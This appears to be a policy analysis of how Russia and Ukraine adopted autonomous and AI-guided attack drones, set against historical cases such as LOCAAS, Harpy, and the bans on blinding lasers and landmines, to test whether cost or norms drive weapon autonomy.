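Pilots can respond to jamming by changing frequency. Schwennesen found that channel-hopping radios built from cheap commercial parts have made the pilot's command link remarkably resistant to Russian jamming. Video is harder to protect because it takes up much more of the radio spectrum. Digital video resists jamming better than analogue, but it costs more and arrives later. A delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can cause a miss, so most front-line FPV drones still use analogue. Babenko wanted to solve the problem for less than $50 and ruled out an expensive video link.

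A second drone can also hover between the pilot and the attack drone and relay the signal. This helps when hills, distance or jamming would block or weaken a direct link. The Wall Street Journal reported that it lets crews work from a bunker and reach targets up to 15 miles away. NORDA, which also uses automation to replace the pilot's link, sells a module that holds a relay drone steady without satellite navigation. The company says units can use it to replace expensive commercial drones with ones that cost an eighth to a tenth as much.

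The most successful alternative is the fibre-optic cable, which also gives the pilot a clear picture. Russia was already flying fibre-optic drones in 2024. Most drones still used radio that year, so *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) exaggerates when it says that fibre-optic drones had made the jamming contest obsolete. But the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, calls the rapid spread of fibre-optic FPV drones a defining trend of Ukraine's drone market in 2025, and attributes it to the harsh jamming.

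In September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and may not be typical, but no comparable figure shows any large Ukrainian force relying as heavily on terminal guidance.

Russia has also kept investing in fibre-optic cable. In November 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's president reported that Russian forces had stepped up their use of fibre-optic Molniya drones in several areas (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026). That month a Chinese company was selling reels of up to 100 kilometres on the Russian market (Safronov, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026). The sale of these reels doesn't prove that a small drone can carry 100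 kilometres of cable into combat without snagging or breaking it. But if cables that long do work, they will weaken one of the better arguments for autonomy, that no affordable link reaches far behind the front.

### Did jamming force autonomy?

Jamming forced both armies to stop relying on an unprotected radio link near the target, but they could do that without handing the final approach to a computer. The National Guard faced heavy jamming and could buy cheap terminal guidance modules, yet it moved mostly to drones controlled by cable. A pilot using a cable has more control than one using terminal guidance, because the pilot can still turn the drone away in the last second. In that force, jamming mainly spread a technology that keeps a human in charge until impact.

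It is uncertain whether cable is also cheaper per hit, because reliable figures for the cable's price and results are missing. The guided drone in the Nemesis example costs $1,200 per hit. A fibre-optic version of the same $500 drone that hit 70 percent of the time would be cheaper per hit if the cable and its equipment added less than $340. At a 60 percent hit rate, the limit would be $220. The National Guard's choice suggests that cable was worth its price, though commanders may also have preferred it for its clear picture.

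A preference for cable is consistent with the cost view, since an army that follows the cost rule will buy whichever technology gives more hits for the money. The order of events is harder to reconcile with that view. Kostiuk and colleagues date the breakthrough of fibre-optic drones to 2024 and that of AI to 2025, so the boom in autonomy came after armies already had a good way to counter jamming. If jamming had been the only reason to buy autonomy modules, cable should have reduced demand for them.

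The most likely reason demand kept growing is that the modules also reduce the skill needed to hit a target. A fibre-optic drone still needs someone who can fly it into a moving vehicle. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. UAS Vision reports that new operators can learn the TFL-1 in about ten seconds, though this presumably refers to the controls rather than the flying. One pilot told Auterion that hitting targets with its system was so easy that it was boring. This is valuable to an army short of experienced pilots, even without jamming.

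Units can also combine the two technologies. The ministry's goal of putting computer vision on every front-line drone would include drones controlled by cable, which don't need it to resist jamming. On these drones, a computer could help an unskilled pilot aim, take over if the cable broke, or point out vehicles the pilot had missed.

Price and jamming explain much about when terminal guidance appeared and where crews first used it, but less about how far it spread. That also depended on pilots' skill, whether the modules worked, and competition from drones controlled by cable.

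### A capability that no strong norm forbade

Terminal guidance is a poor test of whether cost can override a norm, because there was hardly any norm against it. The pilot still chooses the target, and Ukraine's defence ministry openly promotes the technology. In the earlier inequality, the weight of the norm, *N*, was therefore close to zero from the start.

Russia and Ukraine both adopted computer guidance and fibre-optic cable within a few years, although their laws, allies and attitudes to civilian deaths differ greatly. The cost view predicts this similarity, but the norms view also predicts it when no norm applies, so it doesn't help to decide between the two.

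The Ukrainian record is more useful as a measure of how fast a cheap, permitted and apparently effective capability spreads in a desperate war. Terminal guidance went from about 1 percent of new drones in 2024 to an unknown share in late 2026, probably still well short of all of them, even though nobody was holding it back on principle. So if autonomous target selection also takes several years to spread, the delay alone won't be evidence of moral or legal restraint. The comparison would be informative only if target selection lagged well behind terminal guidance in units that had good enough software for both and needed both equally.

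Such a comparison will be hard because the boundary between the two is becoming less clear. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, that a pilot might not see a target that the AI has spotted from a kilometre away and drawn a box around. The pilot still has to approve the attack, so this counts as terminal guidance. But if the target is too small for the pilot to make out, the pilot is relying on the AI to have recognised it correctly.

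## Drones that chose their own targets in 2026

Drones that choose their own targets are a better test of the effect of norms than terminal guidance, which met almost no moral resistance. Russia and Ukraine both face heavy jamming and can buy similar chips, but their declared norms differ. Ukraine says a human must verify targets, while Russia has opposed new international limits on autonomous weapons. According to accounts published in the summer of 2026, both countries had killed people with drones that no pilot was controlling.

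### A strike on a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap plywood drone, flew toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

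Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that the drone had flown without a pilot. The article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The drone had flown in a group of about six, and air defence officials detected no radio signals from any of them. The drones that investigators recovered had cameras but no antennas. They contained Jetson Orin minicomputers from the American company Nvidia, which cost a few hundred dollars each and which Russia can get through resellers.

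The computers' contents were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they found pictures of the terrain, which a drone could compare with the view from its camera to stay on course. They also found code showing which kinds of object the drones had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks.

These findings differ in how much they prove. The lack of an antenna or radio signal rules out a pilot steering by radio, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also send no signal. The terrain pictures don't show that the drone chose a target either. The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) points out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russia's autonomous weapons, that Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching images of the ground in the 1980s. A Jetson can run recognition software, but it can also do other jobs, and Ukrainian intelligence found one in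 a new Russian cruise missile that August. Nvidia confirmed only that the newspaper's photographs showed its product.

The evidence of autonomous targeting therefore rests mainly on the code, which only Ukrainian officials have described reading. It is unclear whether that code came from the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* (2026) reports that investigators recovered readable computers both from this attack and from intact test drones. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) mentions only drones that had not exploded. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two intact drones, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the New York Times article.

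The fatal drone probably ran the same software as the others, since it came from the same series of attacks and its group was equally silent. Investigators are less sure of its target, which Kramer writes was "most likely propane tanks".

### What people had still decided

People had chosen the petrol station, programmed the drone to fly there, and decided which objects its software should be trained to recognise. The software selected only which object at the station to hit.

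A human chose the petrol station and the software chose which propane tank to hit, so whether this was autonomous targeting depends on which counts as the target. A lawyer could compare the station to the chosen tank formation in the American directive, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. The drone would fit the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon more easily, because its users could not know exactly what it would strike.

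Calling the drone "fully autonomous" therefore overstates its autonomy, although the phrase appears even in OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), which records the UN human rights chief's concern. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects."

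The three people died because the drone flew into a building, not because software mistook them for something else. A pilot might have steered around the building, but would then have hit a petrol station in the middle of a city. Russian pilots had attacked such targets before. Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025) reports that an FPV drone hit the gas module of another petrol station in the city in April 2025. The human decision to attack a civilian petrol station endangered people more than the machine's choice of which part to hit.

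The software's task was also easy, because propane tanks don't move, aren't camouflaged and look much alike. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been trying out the drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres. It is unclear why, but one plausible reason is that fixed, familiar objects make it simple to check whether the software works.

### How far Russia had gone

The V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly search an area for its own targets, had been in use for about 15 months when the Molniya tests began in May 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U in June 2025 and said that it too carried a Jetson Orin. That description is evidence of what the drone can do, but it doesn't show how often Russian crews let it choose its own targets.

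CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. If she is right, nobody had previously documented civilian deaths from a V2U that chose its own target. But experts can be slow to learn of these weapons. By later accounts, the V2U had been flying for a month by March 2025. Bondar was still explaining that month that "killer robots" had not reached the Ukrainian battlefield (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, 2025).

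Russia may also be using autonomy against military targets. A Ukrainian brigade commander, Yuriy Fedorenko, said in ArmyInform's *We shoot down tactical-level UAVs* (2026) that Russian crews send an upgraded Lancet attack drone along supply routes, or to places where they have seen artillery or armour. He called it an "autonomous recon-strike complex", which could mean that it picks its own targets. But older Lancets depended on a separate reconnaissance drone to find targets, so Fedorenko may only have meant that the new one does its own scouting while a person watches the video.

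The autonomous Molniya is the best-documented Russian case, but the number in use is uncertain. On 3 July Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russia had begun to use it on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to DSnews.ua's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia launched up to ten Molniyas of all kinds a day in that area. Even if all of them were autonomous, that would be at most about 300 a month, in a war fought with millions of drones. According to Ukrainian assessments, the likely operators are two formations that Russia uses to try out new drones, which also suggests an extended trial.

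The cost view can explain why Russia would want such a drone. A Jetson costs several times as much as a simple terminal guidance module, but it removes the pilot and the radio link. Without the link, the drone is also harder to notice. Many Ukrainians carry detectors that pick up drones' radio signals, but Beskrestnov warned that these no longer helped. Ukraine had to shoot the drones down with interceptors, which costs more than jamming them.

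The Molfar study makes an even stronger version of the argument. It says that Russia already has the hardware and software to do without an operator, and that cheap, numerous weapons make human control unnecessary. It claims that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter because there are so many drones. If a quarter of the drones that would otherwise hit the right target choose a wrong one, each useful hit costs a third more. An army might well accept that to save its pilots, but only if it gives almost no weight to the damage to wrong targets, some of which could be people's homes.

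Yet Russia did not settle on autonomy even for the Molniya. In July Beskrestnov reported that Russia was already testing the fibre-optic version, which keeps a pilot in control. Moral scruples are unlikely to be the reason, since the Russian army attacks petrol stations. A pilot must still have been useful, perhaps for finding moving targets or steering around apartment buildings.

### Ukraine's tests

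The earliest deaths attributed to these drones were those of Russian soldiers in a mid-2024 test. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described the test to New Scientist in June 2026 (*Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut.

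The crew sent ten quadcopters toward the front in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", with instructions to destroy anything in a given area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware. No video shows what the quadcopters attacked. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

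Kokhanovskyy's account is unconfirmed, and he has a commercial interest. According to Small Wars Journal, he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on human control. If the account is true, a Ukrainian drone selected and killed people on its own two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Ruberry (2026) does not rule this out in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, which calls the July victims the first "Russian-inflicted deaths" without a human in the loop.

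This test was also much closer to autonomous targeting than the attack on the petrol station was. Nobody had chosen a building or a vehicle in advance, and the drones apparently did not have to tell one kind of target from another. Distinction depended entirely on the commander's belief that nobody in the area was a civilian, wounded or surrendering.

As far as is known, Ukraine did not repeat the test. A norm may explain this, but an army that cared only about cost per hit could also have decided to keep its pilots after seeing the results. Two soldiers and a truck represent between one and three successful attacks by ten drones, depending on whether the soldiers were in the truck. Unless the later flights missed some of the damage, the success rate was 10 to 30 percent, no better than ordinary FPV drones achieved at the time.

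Later Ukrainian tests took place far behind the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister for six months until President Zelensky dismissed him in the summer of 2026, described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Ukraine had tested it in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

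Fedorov's account is credible as an admission because he had overseen the ministry that says it forbids fully autonomous operation. But he is also an enthusiast. As minister he predicted that cheap drones would soon "search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026), and he told Kramer that he might work for a company developing this weapon. He did not say what the drones in Crimea had attacked. PBS reported that Ukraine's wider campaign there that summer struck rail bridges, oil depots and power infrastructure. If the tests used similar targets, a human may have chosen the site and the drone only which part of it to hit, much as in Zaporizhzhia.

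Fedorov had made a similar claim in 2025 about drones that a larger "mother drone" carries behind Russian lines. According to The Kyiv Independent, he said that AI "independently identifies and selects targets" such as aircraft and air defences, and that a mission costs about $10,000. A crew could again have chosen the airfield in advance.

The Bumblebee shows how a drone's abilities can differ from the way people use it. Swift Beat, a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the drone. Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, which flies it, said in March 2026 that it can pick out and lock onto a target and can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua. But a New York Times feature describes an attack near the village of Borysivka in which a pilot flew a Bumblebee to its target after jamming had stopped two ordinary drones. Once locked on, the drone used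 terminal guidance to finish the attack unaided. *Ukranian Drones*, a repost of the feature, presents this kind of partial automation as routine, and Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) calls the drones semi-autonomous. Working "without a pilot" may mean only terminal guidance, or the brigade may have a more autonomous mode that it seldom uses.

### Comparing the two armies

| | Russia | Ukraine |
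|---|---|---|
| Machine vision on attack drones | Mid to late 2023 | Demonstrated in March 2024 |
| First reported drone able to choose targets | V2U, February 2025 | Ten quadcopters, mid-2024 |
| Use in summer 2026 | Repeated attacks, still described as experimental | Tests, no mass production |
| Known targets | Petrol stations and recruitment centres | Anything in an area in 2024; undisclosed in Crimea |
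| Where | A large city; perhaps supply routes | The front line; occupied Crimea |
| Reported civilian deaths | Three | None |

The Institute for the Study of War's dates for machine vision put Russia slightly ahead on terminal guidance, while Ukraine appears to have been the first to let drones choose their own targets. Both gaps are less than a year. The cost view predicts such similar timing.

The tests also show that Ukraine's norm has limits. The ministry's rule may not have existed in 2024, and tests may be exempt from it, but an army that considered autonomous targeting wrong under all circumstances would not have tested it on live targets with the quadcopters or the drones in Crimea. In the earlier inequality, *N* was too small to prevent tests.

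Norms may have kept Ukraine from going beyond tests. Russia went from its first autonomous Molniya flights to repeated attacks on a city in about two months, while Ukraine was still testing two years after its quadcopters reportedly killed two soldiers. This is what we would expect if norms restrain an army that depends on Western allies and answers to voters. No reported Ukrainian test took place in a Russian-controlled city full of civilians, which also fits this explanation.

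But the difference may have other causes, including money and politics. Robert Brovdi, the drone commander, told the Associated Press in August that his forces had 14 percent of the equipment they needed for the Crimea campaign. A force that short of equipment may not have the money to mass-produce an experimental drone. Political resistance could also have slowed autonomy without anyone objecting on moral grounds. Fedorov said that his plans had met resistance from generals, officials and arms contractors, some of whom wanted to keep selling artillery shells.

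The armies also differ in how much they gain from autonomous targeting. The Molfar study argues that Russia is pursuing full autonomy because it lacks a network like Starlink, which would let pilots attack moving vehicles far behind the front. Ukraine uses Starlink widely. So *G* is probably larger for Russia, and Russia might have moved faster even if the two armies had felt the same about machines choosing whom to kill.

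Evidence about civilian deaths is particularly lopsided. When a Russian drone hits a Ukrainian city, Ukrainian investigators can examine the wreckage and show it to foreign reporters. Independent reporters can't easily work in Crimea, and few outsiders would believe what Russian officials said about a Ukrainian drone that crashed there. So the lack of reported deaths from Ukraine's tests is only weak evidence that there were none. Either side may also mistake an autonomous drone for an ordinary one if the drone destroys itself completely.

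Even accurate counts would not show which army's autonomous targeting was more dangerous. Nobody has published how many autonomous drones either side launched, so there is no rate of wrongful attacks to compare. The counts also depend on what each army chooses to attack, whatever weapon it uses. In August Russian planes dropped eight glide bombs on residential districts of Zaporizhzhia in 90 minutes, killing one person and wounding dozens, as Novikov of the Associated Press reported. A Russian autonomous drone is likely to kill more civilians than a Ukrainian one if people send it to a petrol station in a city, even if both run the same software.

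Concealment is not clear evidence for the norms view either. On that view, armies will hide autonomous targeting, and the Molniya that Ukraine intercepted in July carried a circuit meant to destroy it if anyone opened the cover. But armies try to keep any new technology out of enemy hands. The targeting code was also left unencrypted, which a government worried about its reputation would hardly have done.

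A fairer comparison would look at drones doing the same job for both armies. The closest available pair is the upgraded Lancet that Russia sends along Ukrainian supply routes and the Hornet, a partly AI-run drone that Ukraine uses to attack Russian convoys. The Hornet keeps a link to its pilot. According to a Russian blogger cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, it hides the signal among civilian wifi traffic, which Russia does not jam. If the Lancet does choose its own targets, Russia has given a machine the decision that Ukraine leaves to a person. A norm could explain the difference, or Ukraine may simply have found a cheap link that still gets through. The reason would become clearer if Russia learned to jam the Hornet's signal and Ukraine had to decide whether to let the drone choose its own targets.

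## Weapons that were affordable but withheld or banned

An army that has already bought a weapon has little financial reason to leave it in storage. If armies left effective weapons unused, or gave up cheap and useful ones, that would therefore be evidence against the strong cost thesis.

Several older weapons can help test whether cost or norms were the barrier to autonomous targeting. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, Britain's Brimstone missile, the American LOCAAS munition and Israel's Harpy could choose their own targets long before cheap drones could. Governments have also banned some very cheap weapons.

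### The Tomahawk that hunted ships

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy had in the 1980s, as a loitering weapon. A crew launched it toward an area of sea, where it flew a search pattern until it found a ship. It needed to search because it was slow, taking about half an hour to reach a target 450 kilometres away, and a warship doing 30 knots could move 28 kilometres in that time.

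Tomahawks cost roughly a million dollars each, but the Navy had already paid for these when it removed them from service in the 1990s. Scharre and Horowitz don't explain why it did so. The most likely reason is that the Soviet fleet was no longer much of a threat, while demand was growing for Tomahawks that could hit land targets. The Navy may also have worried that a missile searching a busy sea would hit a merchant ship. A moral objection to machines choosing targets is less likely, since the Navy had kept the missile ready for use for years.

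The Navy is giving the Tomahawk an anti-ship role again, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. That suggests the mission mattered more than any lasting taboo. But newer Tomahawks can receive instructions in flight, so a crew no longer has to give up all control at launch.

### Brimstone in Afghanistan

Brimstone looks like better evidence for norms. The Royal Air Force received the missile in March 2005, according to CSIS, but did not use it in combat until 2009, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. In between, Britain paid to add a laser seeker that let a person guide it. Developing both versions cost £380 million.

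The original Brimstone missile used only radar. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the crew gives Brimstone an area to search instead of a particular target. The crew first has to judge whether friendly troops or civilians might be there. The missile then looks for armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings.

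FlightGlobal (2008) reported that this "fire-and-forget" mode had been a problem for planners since the missile entered service. Britain had wanted a weapon against massed tanks but was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The laser seeker would reduce targeting errors and harm to bystanders. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), advertises human control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement", so such rules affected what customers wanted.

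But the autonomous mode would have been nearly useless in Afghanistan anyway. The Taliban mostly travelled in pickup trucks, on motorcycles and on foot, and nearly all the armoured vehicles belonged to the coalition or the Afghan army. A missile that attacked only armour would have endangered friendly troops without targeting the Taliban, so even a commander with no ethical objections would have left that mode off.

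Britain seems to have been more willing to use the missile's radar guidance elsewhere. In September 2011, by the Ministry of Defence's account, Tornado jets fired about two dozen Brimstones in one salvo at a group of military vehicles near Sebha, in the Libyan desert. The crews could hardly have guided that many missiles by laser at once, so they probably relied on radar. People had picked out the group, which makes the attack semi-autonomous under the American directive. Fear of misidentification explains Britain's record better than cost or a general objection to autonomy, because its restraint depended on where the missile would be searching.

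### Why the Air Force did not buy LOCAAS

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a jet-powered munition weighing about 45 kilograms and meant to do much of what people now expect from autonomous drones. Barry Watts described it in a 2007 study for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. An aircraft would release it up to 100 kilometres from the target area. It would search about 50 square kilometres with a laser radar, compare what it found with a stored catalogue of missile launchers, air-defence vehicles and armour, and attack a match.

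The military had a real need for munitions that could search for targets. After the 1991 Gulf War, researchers could not confirm that coalition jets had destroyed any Iraqi Scud launchers, although aircrews had claimed about 100. The launchers came out of hiding, fired and left before anyone could hit them. A swarm of munitions already searching the area might have hit them in time.

*Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a 1999 programme summary from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a target price of $33,000 each for an order of 12,000. By late 2005 the programme's manager at Lockheed Martin expected $75,000 each, even for an order of 50,000, which was nearly double the original target after inflation. CSBA thought LOCAAS would be a bargain compared with a cruise missile even at $100,000. At $75,000 each, if one LOCAAS in ten destroyed a launcher that nothing else could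 hit, the munitions would cost $750,000 per launcher destroyed, which an air force trying to stop missile attacks on cities would probably pay.

It is less clear how well LOCAAS could recognise targets. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that an unpowered version picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tanks in one test, but its flight began less than two kilometres away, and the report mentions no civilian vehicles. CSBA called the recognition work surprisingly successful, but the programme's own slides were more cautious. FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued* says that the powered version needed advanced recognition software to limit false alarms over a wide area, and FAS's *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs* says that limits on collateral damage required robust recognition.

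The Air Force then insisted on a data link so that a person could intervene. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a later test, LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes and sent back the targets it found, with an operator in the loop. The Air Force accepted the link's added cost and vulnerability to jamming to keep a person involved, which is hard to explain if only cost per hit matters.

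The Air Force never fielded LOCAAS. CSBA, writing when cancellation looked likely, blamed "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms" more than cost or immature technology. SIPRI also says controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, alongside technical and cost problems, that the United States, Britain and Germany cancelled such weapons. But SIPRI's evidence for the Air Force's reluctance is the CSBA study, so the two sources aren't independent on that point.

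CSBA suspects that the US Army dropped a similar loitering missile for the same reason, but the Army's history makes this doubtful. It had earlier abandoned a missile that a soldier steered through a fibre-optic cable, even though simulated versions ranked second only to the Apache helicopter at destroying tanks in a 1998 experiment. The Army may therefore have dropped the loitering missile for reasons unrelated to autonomy. It also raised concerns about the loitering missile's cost in its budget documents.

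The American military did accept machines choosing among targets in a small area. Scharre and Horowitz describe the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which releases submunitions that home in on individual vehicles in a group that a person has selected. A 2021 report by CNAS, another Washington think tank, describes an Army missile designed to carry six submunitions that would do the same up to 190 miles away. Scharre and Horowitz note that a weapon searching a wide area may need no better sensor or software than one that homes in on a nearby target. The Air Force was probably troubled by its lack of control over where LOCAAS went and what the weapon might find.

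LOCAAS supports the norms view better than the other cases do, although the evidence is ambiguous. CSBA says the Air Force feared the weapon "running amok", a phrase that covers both a machine making mistakes and a machine having too much authority. Norms can also encourage autonomy. *Fighting in the Future Tense* (Sherman, 2022) argues that the United States develops autonomous weapons despite growing international objections because the norms of global governance conflict with those of the security world. An officer may feel a duty to keep control of a weapon and also a duty to develop new ones before an enemy does.

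### Why Israel built the Harpy

Israel went ahead with the Harpy at about the time the United States, Britain and Germany were starting similar projects, which they later cancelled. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM can fly for only about four and a half minutes, so its users must know of a particular radar before they fire. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours.

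China reportedly paid about $55 million for roughly 100 Harpy drones in the 1990s, or around $550,000 each, several times the estimate for LOCAAS. Israel also sold the Harpy to Turkey, South Korea and India. None of these governments seems to have considered its autonomy a reason not to buy it.

Israel had a particular need for such a weapon because destroying air defences had been important in its 1982 war in Lebanon, and the Harpy grew out of that experience. The United States could more easily do without one because it had HARM anti-radar missiles and plenty of aircraft to launch them. It developed a loitering anti-radar missile called Tacit Rainbow but never deployed it.

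A radar is also unusually easy to recognise by its transmissions. The Harpy can still endanger civilians, because it cannot detect whether any are near the radar, but its recognition task is much simpler than that of a drone looking for enemy trucks.

The Harop, a later Israeli drone, has both an autonomous mode and one in which an operator can call off the attack until the last few seconds. SIPRI finds that users seem to reserve the autonomous mode for air defences and keep a person involved against targets such as armoured vehicles. Price can't explain this choice, because both modes are on the same drone, as with the four modes of Aegis. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in the loop. Software that recognised buses could not have distinguished volunteers from commuters.

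Buyers of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, were just as cautious. Its makers designed it to detect, warn and shoot people without human help, but prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company added modes with more human control, including one that requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. According to the company, every customer had chosen the password mode by the time of SIPRI's survey. The reported customers include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to guard air bases. Neither government faces much pressure from voters over autonomous weapons, but their staff walk around those bases, and the gun can't tell a soldier from a civilian.

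| Weapon | What it could select | Cost | What happened | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships | About $1 million each | In service in the 1980s; removed in the 1990s | Its main target disappeared; perhaps fear of hitting merchant ships |
| Brimstone | Armoured vehicles | £380 million to develop both versions | First used in 2009, after Britain added laser guidance | Fear of misidentification; autonomous mode of little use in Afghanistan |
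| LOCAAS | Missile launchers, air defences, armour | $75,000 each (estimate) | Never fielded | Reluctance to give up control, mixed with cost and fear of mistakes |
| Harpy | Radars | About $550,000 each (reported) | Fielded and exported | Strong need and easily recognised targets |

None of these weapons cleanly disproves the strong cost thesis. Forces that held back usually had a selfish reason to fear mistakes or little to gain from autonomy. Bans provide better evidence because governments openly gave up a weapon and explained why.

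### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such weapons were close to entering service. A Chinese company had shown a portable one at an arms fair that year. The US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that October. The United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

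The ban on blinding laser weapons has held even though lasers powerful enough to damage eyes have become so cheap that hobbyists can buy them online. Armies already use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

The ban on blinding lasers held partly because armies gave up little by accepting it. Guns already put soldiers out of the fight, and a laser needs a clear line of sight. The protocol also lets armies keep the lasers they care about most, including those that dazzle people temporarily, attack sensors or measure range, even if a range-finder accidentally blinds someone. Soldiers had reason to support the ban too, since many dread blindness and any army that used these weapons could expect the same in return.

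A breach would be hard to hide for long, because doctors would see groups of soldiers with similar eye injuries. But no state has faced defeat because it lacked a blinding laser, so the ban has never been under much pressure. It is good evidence that a norm can hold as a weapon gets cheaper, if the weapon has little military value.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines were harder to give up because they cost as little as a few dollars each, need no crew and slow attacking infantry. But both soldiers and children can set them off, and they can keep killing for decades after a war. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. More than 160 states joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not.

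Mines are automatic weapons, though much simpler than drones that search for targets. Scharre and Horowitz explain that people usually leave mines out of debates about autonomous weapons because they are simple and stay in place. But the moral objection is similar, because the person who lays a mine also doesn't know who will set it off.

Finland is the clearest evidence against the strong cost thesis. It has a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, and its armed forces had long considered mines useful for defending it. Finland joined the treaty anyway in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines over the next few years. The mines were cheap and already paid for, and replacing them with other defences cost more than keeping them. Finland's wish to be in good standing with its European partners probably mattered as much as concern for civilians, but both are norms in the sense used here,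 and Finland would have kept its mines if *N* were zero.

Finland's later decision to leave the treaty supports the moderate thesis. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. All five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Mines had been cheap all along, so price explains neither why these countries joined nor why they left. They had come to expect a greater gain from mines because Russia had invaded Ukraine, was using mines there on a huge scale and had never accepted the ban.

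Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. It may feel safer because its border is only about 200 kilometres long and it has been in NATO since 1949. Still, its decision shows that bordering Russia does not automatically lead a country to abandon the norm.

The five countries left openly and gave six months' notice, as the treaty requires. A government that thought the rule meant nothing could have stayed and stockpiled mines in secret. Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the country leaving is at war. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty doesn't provide for.

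Substitutes for the banned mines exist, but none is as cheap and simple. The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off by command, and drones may become another substitute. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, lists denying ground to the enemy among the missions that autonomous weapons could perform. If drones can do that well, a country may find it easier to do without the banned mines, but it would then have a new reason to want drones that choose their own targets.

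### Submarines and merchant ships

The rules on submarine warfare collapsed. Under the older law of the sea, a warship normally had to stop an enemy merchant ship and get the people aboard to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main advantage and could be rammed or shelled if the merchant ship was armed. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking merchant ships without warning.

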